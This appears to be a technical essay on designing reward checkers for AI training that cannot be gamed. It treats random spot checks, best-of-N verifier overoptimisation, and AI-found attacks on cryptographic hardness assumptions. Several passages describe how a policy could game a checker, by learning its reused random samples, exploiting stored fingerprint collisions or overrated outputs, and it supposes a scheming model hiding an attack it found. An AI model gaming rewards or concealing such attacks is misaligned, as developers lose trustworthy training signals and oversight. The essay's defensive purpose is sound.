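A thousand false rewards in a billion episodes would probably do little harm, because the policy cannot learn to reproduce them as it could if it had found a bug. The same false answer still has at most a one-in-a-million chance of passing next time. The policy may learn that submitting a false answer is slightly better than admitting failure, but the developer can prevent this by deducting a hundredth of a point for each rejected answer, which is about ten thousand times the expected gain from submitting a false one.

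### Why the random choices must be fresh

These calculations assume that the checker makes new random choices in every episode. For example, if the policy submits a record of 1,000 entries, half of them false, and the checker inspects a new random sample of 20 each time, the record passes less than once in a million attempts.

If the checker inspects the same 20 of a record's 1,000 entries throughout training, the policy can identify them in at most 1,000 episodes by falsifying a different entry each time and tracking which records pass. It can then falsify the other 980. The policy does not need to plan this, because training reinforces the false entries that pass and discourages the ones that fail.

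Even a policy that never probes single entries benefits when the checker reuses its random choices. If the policy always falsifies half the record, choosing the entries at random, its first success still takes about a million attempts. After that, falsifying the same entries works every time, so a billion-episode run could reward hundreds of millions of false records. With fresh choices, one success doesn't help the policy in the next episode, and the same run would reward only about a thousand. Programmers often fix the seed of a random number generator to make an experiment exactly repeatable. If the checker restarts from the same seed in each episode, it makes the same choices every time.

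### A running bound for a human checker

A human checker also makes mistakes, and may want to decide along the way how many questions to ask. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) prove a bound that allows for both. In their main example, a language model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts, and an organiser checks randomly chosen requirements, such as the rule that two sessions with the same speaker can't overlap.

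Let q be the largest probability that a false claim passes a correctly performed check, and let c be the smallest probability that the person performs the check correctly. Even if every botched check lets the false claim through, the claim passes with probability at most

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

The organiser keeps a score M, which starts at 1. Each passed check divides M by q̄, and a failed check ends the review with a rejection. The organiser accepts the claim once M reaches 1/δ, where δ is the chance of error they will tolerate.

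If the claim is false, each check multiplies M by 1/q̄ with probability at most q̄ and sets it to zero otherwise, so the expected value of M never rises above 1. By Ville's inequality, the probability that M ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. This bound is anytime-valid, meaning that it holds at every point in the review at once. It still holds if the organiser stops whenever M is high enough and the model adapts its answers.

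If one of 100 requirements is violated, q is 0.99. If the organiser performs 90% of checks correctly, q̄ is 0.991, and accepting the schedule at δ = 5% requires 332 passed checks. Checking all 100 requirements directly would take fewer checks, so random checks make sense only when each one has a good chance of exposing an error. Each extra check also increases the chance that a tired organiser will reject a schedule with no conflicts.

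The theorem takes q and c as given, and both limits must hold after every possible conversation and against every strategy. This is a demanding assumption for c, because a model could give accurate answers in a form that is hard to check. As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, an average success rate across people or tasks does not establish such a limit, and nobody has yet tested whether people can do these checks reliably.

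The guarantee also covers only one review of one fixed claim. Each revised answer starts a new review, and the theorem doesn't limit the total error across reviews. To bound that total in training, the developer would have to multiply δ by the number of reviews. An error of 5% may be acceptable to a person making one decision, but a billion reviews would need an error of about 2⁻⁴⁰ each, which in the schedule example takes 3,067 passed checks per review.

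### Comparing the training budget with an attack

For a computational guarantee, the developer compares the compute needed for the best known attack with all the compute the policy could use. Companies often keep their training figures secret, as RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) notes, so outsiders must rely on estimates. The research group Epoch AI listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run in mid-2026, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites an October 2026 New York Times figure of nearly 10²⁷ operations for GPT-6 Astra.

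A company can do more computation than a single training run uses. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects that one Microsoft site could do more than 225 such runs a month by the end of 2027. At 10²⁵ operations or more per run, that is at least 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations a year.

| Computation | Operations | In bits |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every 80-bit key | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 80 |
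| Training Grok 4 (Epoch AI) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 89 |
| Training GPT-6 Astra (Parekh) | Nearly 10²⁷ | 90 |
| The Microsoft site for a year (from Lee's forecast) | At least 2.7 × 10²⁸ | 94 |
| Trying every 128-bit key | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 128 |

The table counts one operation per key, but testing a key takes many, so the real margins are somewhat wider. Even at one operation per key, trying every 128-bit key would take as much computation as 340 billion training runs of 10²⁷ operations, which is a margin of 38 bits. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the margin would shrink by 2.3 bits a year and last more than 16 years. An 80-bit key would already be within reach, since a single run of 10²⁷ operations performs more than 800 operations for every possible key.

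A margin can also shrink when the checker protects many secrets at once. The proof for the login server loses a factor of N, the number of accounts. If a checker stores 2³⁰ random 128-bit secrets in the same way, one per episode, the policy can apply f to a guess and compare the result with every stored value. Finding one of the secrets then takes about 2⁹⁸ operations, about 300 times as many as a 10²⁷-operation training run. The developer can prevent this by feeding the episode number into f along with the secret, so that each guess tests only one episode. Without such a fix, the developer must accept either less assurance or a slower system with longer keys, as Bellare and colleagues point out for reductions in general.

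The training budget also omits some of the compute a policy can use. A coding agent can write a search program and run it on other machines, and copies of a finished model can keep looking for weaknesses after training ends. The compute used to run models, called inference compute, is growing quickly. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares that growth in the capacity to run AI agents with a 2.6-fold increase in computing capacity. Still, a thousand times more compute would reduce a 38-bit margin by only ten bits.

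The compute budget has to include all the work whose results can reach the policy, because a policy can reuse earlier results. The computation in a single episode is a tiny share of that total. Suppose a checker compares files by a 256-bit fingerprint. Finding two files with the same fingerprint takes only about 2¹²⁸ attempts, because any matching pair will do. Once somebody has found a pair, it works against the checker in every later episode. The policy might also learn of a pair from an earlier model or a public web page.

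Bellare and colleagues count the length of an attacker's program as part of its running time, so a giant table of stored answers adds to that total. A policy's weights can likewise store answers that took far more computation to find than to look up. A developer can make stored pairs of files with matching fingerprints useless by giving the fingerprint function a new random key in each episode, after the policy has submitted its file. However, a faster method of finding such pairs would still help the policy, whatever the key.

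### What developers measure when there is no bound

Tests, AI judges and learned reward models have no security figure like 2⁻⁴⁰ or 2¹²⁸. The ε in concrete security is the highest success rate that any attacker with a given budget can achieve. A proof can bound that rate, but an experiment only measures the attacks somebody tried, and a better one may exist.

Zhang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 defend deliberately wrong answers to 198 science questions before a weaker judge, Claude Haiku 4.5. The judge accepted 12 of the wrong answers. It accepted 18 when the researchers also told Sonnet to keep up a convincing defence and mentioned that the judge was a smaller model, though the difference may be due to chance. A developer can't estimate how many wrong answers the judge would accept during training by multiplying these rates by the number of episodes, because training would select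 for arguments that succeed more often.

Researchers measure how a checker's errors change as optimization pressure grows. One method that needs little compute is best-of-N selection, in which a model produces N answers and the checker picks the one it scores highest. Reddy and Karmakar define soundness under pressure as the average true quality of the checker's choice divided by that of a perfect checker's choice, so a perfect checker scores 1 at every N.

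Their theory treats an answer's score P and its true quality G as normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and with a correlation of ρ. Then

G = ρP + √(1 − ρ²) Z,

where Z is noise unrelated to the score. Choosing the highest score does nothing to Z on average, so the expected quality of the chosen answer is ρ times the expected highest score. With ρ = 0.5, the checker gets half the benefit that a perfect checker would get from the same N answers. For large N, it needs about N^(1/ρ²) answers to catch up, which is N⁴ in this case. More answers always help in this model, because the noise contains nothing to exploit.

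In 2023 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton trained policies against fixed reward models and found that as the reward model's score rose, true quality peaked and then fell. Researchers call this overoptimisation. The simple theory can't produce this decline, which requires errors that selection can exploit.

### Weak and strong verifiers up to N = 4,096

Reddy and Karmakar tested their theory on short programs written with ten possible instructions. A program's true quality was the share of 16 test cases it got right. The weak verifier was a simple linear model that used only surface features of the code. The strong one used decision trees and 359 features. Its scores correlated with true quality at about 0.77, compared with 0.50 for the weak verifier.

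As N grew to 4,096, soundness under pressure fell from 0.94 to 0.32 for the weak verifier and from 0.94 to 0.59 for the strong one. The true quality of the weak verifier's choices peaked at 0.191 when N was 256 and was 0.184 with sixteen times as many programs. The strong verifier's choices kept improving, from 0.056 to 0.357, but fell further behind a perfect verifier's. A run of a billion episodes makes about 260,000 times as many attempts as the largest of these tests, so a developer should not assume that even the strong verifier would remain reliable in training.

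Reddy and Karmakar had registered ten predictions in advance. Six held, if a partial success counts, and three failed:

- They expected the weak verifier's choices to get worse at high N, as they had in a smaller experiment, but their quality levelled off.
- They expected the correlation to predict how much of a perfect verifier's benefit a real one would get. The weak verifier got 0.32 instead of about 0.50.
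- They expected the formula N^(1/ρ²) to be accurate at practical sizes. At N from 4 to 16, it overstated the number of answers needed by a factor of 8 to 24.

The remaining prediction was that the strong verifier would decline too, but the test for it was invalid. It compared the final result with the highest of 13 noisy measurements, which can suggest a decline even when the curve is rising.

They later replaced the ordinary correlation with a rank correlation, since best-of-N depends only on which answer ranks first. The new version predicted the soundness of a real language-model judge with a median error of 4% on only 21 problems, but it was less accurate on the artificial programs. Rescaling a judge's scores can't improve its choices, because the same answer still ranks first.

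### Selection without deception

The same researchers had two Claude models judge Python programs without running them, then used the programs' tests to measure true quality. On one benchmark, the weaker judge's soundness fell from 0.835 with two programs to 0.729 with 32. The stronger judge's fell from 0.855 to 0.821, which could be due to chance. This is encouraging for developers who can afford a stronger judge, but the problems were easy for that judge.

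They also asked a model to write subtly wrong code that would impress the judge. It mostly wrote correct code, which the judge underrated by about 0.21 on average. When they instead picked whichever of 32 honest attempts the weaker judge overrated most, the average overrating was 0.53. Here, selecting among honest attempts misled the judge far more than asking for deception did.

Reinforcement learning puts more pressure on a checker than picking from a fixed set of outputs, because each update changes what the policy produces next. In the training run described earlier, the policy exploited a fixed reward model and ended up writing useless fragments of about 17 tokens.

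Refitting the reward model on real test results for a tenth of recent attempts prevented most of this damage, and the policy ended up passing 40% of tests. When a language model's judgments replaced the test results, it passed 29%. These figures come from one run of each method with a small model, so the difference could be partly luck.

Reddy and Karmakar also predicted that the reward model's error on the checked attempts would track the gap between reward and true performance, with a rank correlation of at least 0.5, but the correlation was only 0.06. The test results helped to repair the reward model, but the size of its errors did not show how far the policy was exploiting it.

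## Whether hardness assumptions survive AI attackers

The 38-bit margin in the previous section assumes that the policy has no faster attack than trying every 128-bit key. A faster method could eliminate that margin. If an attack halved the bits of security, a training run of 10²⁷ operations would have enough compute to carry it out about 50 million times. An AI model roughly halved the bits of security of the signature scheme HAWK, which prompted Matthew Green's comments on Anthropic's results in July 2026.

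In the following months, AI systems refuted a well-known conjecture about hard problems, proved another, and found weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet. Each result matters for a reward checker to the extent that it changes the computation needed for an attack at the sizes people use.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In 1999 Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), a much stronger version of P ≠ NP. It concerns 3-SAT, the satisfiability problem for formulas whose clauses each mention at most three variables. Trying every assignment of n variables takes about 2ⁿ steps. Under ETH, there is a constant δ > 0 such that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in fewer than about 2^(δn) steps, so a better algorithm could shrink the exponent by at most a constant factor.

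OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted ETH in October 2026. According to Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of the company's algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million tokens of output and no human input. OpenAI announced its own algorithm on 26 October, and Anthropic published the next day. Both results have Lean proofs, though OpenAI's covers a slightly weaker bound. For clauses of any fixed length, the algorithms count all the satisfying assignments in time

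2^O(n log log n / √(log n)).

The fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below δn for every δ.

*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains one version of OpenAI's method with the formula "(x or z) and (y or z)", which is equivalent to "(x and y) or z", the formula from the sum-check protocol. If the two clauses shared no variable, one could count the solutions of each separately and multiply the counts. For 100 variables split evenly between two clauses with none in common, that means trying 2 × 2⁵⁰ assignments instead of 2¹⁰⁰. Separate counting doesn't work here because both clauses contain z.

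The algorithm gets around this by changing which variables the second clause uses. It writes each clause as a polynomial that equals 1 when the clause is true and 0 when it is false, so multiplying the polynomials and summing over all eight assignments gives the count. It then replaces z in the second clause with (1 − T)z + Ty, for a number T of its choosing, and the total becomes 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the second clause depends only on y, so the two clauses share no variables. The first has three solutions and the second has one, which gives a total of 3. The slope there is −2, so the algorithm can extend the line back to T = 0 to get the true count, 5.

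A large formula gives a curve instead of a line, and the algorithm needs the curve's value and rates of change at several settings of T. The rates of change take a lot of computation, because the clauses separate only at the chosen settings and not at values close to them. Most of the proof is about keeping that computation well below 2ⁿ steps.

### When the new algorithm starts to help

The fraction in the exponent shrinks very slowly. With natural logarithms, it is about 0.71 for a million variables and 0.38 for 10⁸⁰ variables, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. The O in the exponent stands for an unspecified constant that multiplies the fraction. Dias and Lima calculate that if this constant were 3, the general bound would be faster than trying every assignment only above about 10¹²⁶ variables.

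The real constants are far worse. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from OpenAI's own parameter choices that the algorithm tries every assignment unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. No computer's memory could hold an input that large.

Even above Szeider's threshold, the algorithm may not be faster than exhaustive search. Dias and Lima traced the constants through the proof of the best bound and found that, for formulas with a limited number of clauses per variable, the bound guarantees no speed-up until the number of variables and clauses exceeds about 2 to the power of a billion. The published algorithm doesn't threaten anything in use, though later ones may have much smaller constants.

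Smaller constants alone would not break a cipher. An attacker using this method would write a 3-SAT formula whose solution reveals the key, with a variable for each bit of the key and each intermediate bit of the encryption. If the formula had 10,000 variables, the new bound would be about 2⁷³⁰⁰ steps even with a hidden constant of 1, while trying every 128-bit key takes 2¹²⁸. ETH was also a claim about the hardest formulas, while cryptography needs random instances to be hard.

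### An older hypothesis takes over

Researchers had used ETH to derive hundreds and perhaps thousands of lower bounds for other problems. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) argue in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that most of this work still holds with small changes. They propose falling back on the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt put forward in 1990. Under SH, for every constant ε > 0, no algorithm solves satisfiability on formulas of length L in time 2^(L^(1−ε)).

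SH rules out fewer algorithms than ETH did. An algorithm that took 2^(n^0.99) steps would refute both, but the new algorithms refute only ETH, because the exponent in their running time eventually exceeds n^c for every c < 1.

Many lower bounds come from a reduction that turns a 3-SAT formula of size s into an instance of another problem. Brunner and colleagues prove that if the instance has size about sᵇ, SH rules out any algorithm for the other problem that takes 2^(L^(1/b − ε)) steps on inputs of length L. For example, one reduction squares a formula's size to make it planar, meaning that it can be drawn without crossings. Under ETH, solving planar formulas takes at least about 2^(c√n) steps for some constant c. Under SH, the bound is nearly as strong, with an exponent of at least n^(0.5 − ε).

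This is a good repair for the theory, but weak evidence that SH is true. SH's main advantage over ETH is that nobody has refuted it yet. Brunner and colleagues also list weaker hypotheses to use if SH fails. None of them gives a checker's designer a security margin, because a claim about all sufficiently large inputs doesn't determine how many operations it takes to break a 128-bit key.

The collapse of ETH also doesn't make every problem whose presumed hardness depended on it easy. Reductions from 3-SAT work in only one direction. If 3-SAT is easier than expected, we lose a reason to believe the other problem is hard, but it may still be hard. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (Chukhin, 2026) gives the example of Orthogonal Vectors. Given two lists of n binary strings, the task is to find one string from each list with no position where both have a 1. Checking every pair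 takes about n² comparisons, and the conjecture that no method is much faster for moderately long strings remains open.

### 3SUM and elliptic curves

Another conjecture was refuted the same month. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of n given integers add up to zero. Simple methods take about n² steps, and many lower bounds were proved by assuming that no algorithm could improve the exponent. Chukhin reports that Alman and Vassilevska Williams solved the problem in O(n^1.9992) steps for integers of polynomial size, and that others soon found simpler proofs and faster algorithms.

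For a list of a billion integers, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 saves less than 2% of the work, ignoring constants. Saving half would require a list of about 2¹²⁵⁰ integers. A cryptographic scheme built on 3SUM would have lost the theorem that supports it but almost none of its practical security margin.

The elliptic-curve result concerns a problem that protects real systems. An elliptic curve is a set of points with a rule for adding them. Adding a point G to itself a times is quick even when a has hundreds of digits, because one can keep doubling. Recovering a from G and the result is the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem. On a well-chosen 256-bit curve, the best established methods for ordinary computers take about 2¹²⁸ steps. Guan and colleagues cite a subexponential algorithm for this problem that builds on the refutations of ETH. If its constants are as enormous as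 those of the 3-SAT algorithms, it poses no threat to 256-bit curves. But it removes a common argument for elliptic curves, that they seemed to lack the subexponential attacks known for factoring.

Recent mathematics has also strengthened one security reduction. In the Diffie–Hellman protocol, two people publish aG and bG, keep a and b secret, and both compute abG as a shared key. Anyone who can find discrete logarithms can break the protocol. For thirty years, the proof of the converse, that anyone who can break the protocol can also find discrete logarithms, depended on an unproved claim about numbers with only small prime factors. *A Little Advice Suffices* (Zhou, 2026) removes the need for that claim by using a new OpenAI theorem about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function.

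Zhou's reduction works in any group of prime order, but it needs a short string of advice that depends only on the order. For a 256-bit order, the advice takes less than a kilobyte. The theorem shows that Diffie–Hellman is essentially as hard as computing discrete logarithms, but it doesn't prove that either problem is hard.

### Hardness that has been proved

On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, a famous hardness conjecture. According to Aaronson, Anthropic's proof shows that a circuit for the permanent of an n × n matrix needs at least exp(Ω(log^(4/3) n)) operations, where Ω hides a constant factor, and OpenAI's proof gives the same bound with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both bounds grow faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than the roughly 2ⁿ operations the best known method uses.

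Even this theorem gives no useful security margin. If the hidden constant were 1 and the logarithms base 2, Anthropic's bound for a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix would be about three million operations, only three times the number of entries. The theorem also covers only circuits that add and multiply, and only worst-case matrices.

P versus NP was still open on 28 November, when *AI's assault on the impossible* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) surveyed the speculation about it. Aaronson had lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after ETH was refuted, then raised it to 96% after the proof that VP ≠ VNP. In a later post, which Basu and Sabin quote, he wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off.

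Resolving whether P equals NP would not settle whether a given checker is safe. A proof that P ≠ NP would leave open whether one-way functions exist, as Impagliazzo's five worlds illustrate. If P were instead proved equal to NP, almost all cryptography would be breakable in theory but "not necessarily broken in practice", as the cryptographer Nicky Mouha told Basu and Sabin, because the algorithm might be too slow to use.

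Unconditional lower bounds are still far from useful to developers. Chukhin proves strong ones for Orthogonal Vectors, but only against circuits with a fixed number of layers. He notes that nobody has proved, for general circuits, that any problem in NP needs a number of gates that grows faster than linearly with input length.

### The December disclosures

On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) advised operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand both quantum and ordinary computers. Its announcement, quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), referred to the discoveries that AI companies had reported to the government.

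Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that the NSA called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, a "significant threat", while a joint statement by the NSA and two other US agencies said that the advances did not pose an "immediate and widespread threat". Both descriptions can be true because adversaries already collect encrypted messages to decrypt later. A method that becomes practical in five years would still expose messages sent today.

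Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models. The companies did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

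Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who had also been briefed, said that the discovery was new and valid but posed no immediate threat (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had also been briefed, advised people to assume that it affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves. The NSA's advice also suggests this, since it tells organisations to inventory their public-key algorithms, the kind that post-quantum standards replace. But without the methods, an outsider cannot tell whether an attack on a 256-bit elliptic curve would take 2¹²⁰ operations or 2⁶⁰.

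Most of the checkers described so far rely on one-way functions, fingerprints and pseudorandom generators rather than public-key cryptography. Designers can build all three without RSA or elliptic curves. If Prince is right about which systems are affected, these checkers are probably as safe as before.

The timing is more troubling, because a developer who calculated a margin from published attacks in autumn 2026 could have been wrong without any way to know it. In June, Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) described a world in which AI delivers most of the benefits of P = NP "while our cryptographic codes remain unbreakable". That was reasonable given the public evidence. The first public hint of the discoveries seems to have been a rumour. Basu and Sabin report that a week before the NSA's announcement, Aaronson wrote that he was virtually certain, from several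 reliable sources, that AI companies were holding back cryptographic "bombshells".

### The attack on lattices

The companies say their findings do not affect the post-quantum standards of the US standards agency NIST, which use different mathematics. But another Anthropic result, published on 30 November, is relevant to two of those standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Web browsers already use ML-KEM to agree on keys, and ML-DSA is a signature scheme. Both depend on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Both use lattices with extra algebraic structure so that they run faster.

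Until then, the most practical attacks ignored that structure. Anthropic's model found a quantum algorithm that exploits it and solves some of these problems in quasi-polynomial time, roughly n^((log n)^c) for some constant c. In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) concludes that two central problems, Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, can no longer count as hard for quantum computers, though the algorithm would be impractical even on a large quantum computer.

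Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the standards use a structure of degree 256, 512 or 1,024, while the attack needs extremely large degrees. At the standard sizes, the new attack takes vastly more computation than older attacks that are already far from feasible, according to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers.

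Anthropic found no faster attack on unstructured lattices and no faster attack of any kind for ordinary computers, which CIRG regards as meaningful evidence that unstructured lattices are secure. CIRG nevertheless expects improved attacks soon and says the key question is whether they will make the standards themselves easier to break. Ryan recommends reassessing the strength of the keys but advises people who already use these standards to do nothing for now, since a hasty replacement is more likely to introduce a mistake than to prevent an attack.

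In the days before the announcement, someone also used AI to defeat a small cryptographic scheme without solving its hard problem. Charles Hoskinson, one of the people briefed in advance, had posted a cryptographic fingerprint of the paper's title so that he could later prove he had known it. As Aaronson recounts, Michael DeBono then used two AI models to guess plausible titles until one matched. The fingerprint function worked as intended, but the title could be guessed because it was not random. The login server has the same weakness when users choose their own passwords. Better guessing weakens every secret that a person makes up, so a checker's secrets should come from a random number generator.

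### When the policy finds the attack first

Cryptographers usually learn of a new attack from a paper and then replace whatever it breaks. People who run a reward checker may get no such warning, because the model most likely to discover an attack is a company's newest one, which the company is still training. Unreleased models found the weaknesses announced in December, and Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm was eleven days old when it became public.

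The work involved is small by the standards of training. If episodes average 10,000 tokens, a policy writes 14 million tokens in 1,400 episodes. But a policy training on coding tasks won't necessarily break a fingerprint function by accident. An attack on a sound function gives no reward until it works, so ordinary training does not reinforce the early steps towards one. More plausibly, the policy learns the attack elsewhere, for example while training on mathematics, and then applies it when it recognises the function in a checker.

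Cheating could then go from never succeeding to succeeding in nearly every episode, as with the debugging code that a policy can read in the checker's source. The developer's calculated margin would not change, because it would still be based on the best published attack.

### Designing checkers for broken assumptions

The most reliable protection is a check that needs no hardness assumption. Even a policy that learns to factor instantly can't find two whole numbers that certify a false greatest common divisor, because none exist. Guan and colleagues make this argument for their rewinding protocol. Existing proof systems, such as those used in blockchains, are efficient but depend on cryptographic assumptions, some chosen mainly for speed, and Guan and colleagues doubt that relying on these is prudent for supervising AI. A statistically sound check still needs random bits that the policy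 can't predict. A developer who doesn't want to trust a pseudorandom generator can get these bits from a device that measures physical noise.

Where a check does need a hardness assumption, the developer can use larger parameters, but how much this helps depends on the attack. The table starts with a problem of size 1,024 and ignores constants.

| Steps in the best attack | Increase in size needed to double the bits of security |
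|---|---|
| 2^(n/2) | 2 times |
| 2^(√n) | 4 times |
| n^(log₂ n) | About 18 times |
| n³ | 1,024 times |

A 256-bit key therefore restores the 38-bit margin if an attack halves the bits of security. If a quasi-polynomial attack became practical, the larger sizes needed to resist it would soon make honest use too slow, and a practical polynomial attack would force the developer to switch to a different hard problem. A reward checker can use more generous parameters than most systems because computing a longer fingerprint takes very little computation compared with running a large model.

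Otto reports that the NSA advises that the ability to replace an algorithm is no less important than its strength. CIRG also recommends systems that can swap schemes quickly, and hybrids that combine schemes based on different mathematics. A checker could compute two fingerprints of each file with unrelated functions and require both to match. A policy would then need to find two different files whose fingerprints match under both functions.

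Replacing an algorithm is much easier for a developer than for the public. The US government recently moved its deadline for converting federal systems up from 2035 to 2030, but the conversion still gets years because millions of machines have to change together. A developer who runs both the policy and the checker can change a fingerprint function in an afternoon. The check also only has to hold until training has used the reward, so an attack found five years later does no harm to a finished run. If the developer discovers an attack during the run, they can restore a copy of the policy saved before the cheating began, provided they can tell from the logs when that was.

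All of this depends on learning that an assumption has failed. Anthropic and OpenAI say they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release partly because finding a weakness early gives defenders time to act. A developer could do the same for a checker by giving a copy of the policy a large compute budget and asking it to break the functions the checker uses. The developer could repeat the test at regular points in training and openly reward any break by more than the policy could gain by using it to cheat.

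A failed search for attacks is only weak evidence of safety, because the policy may later find one that the search missed. A scheming model might also find an attack during the search and not report it. Repeating the search with models from other developers would reduce that risk, though those models may be weaker than the policy.
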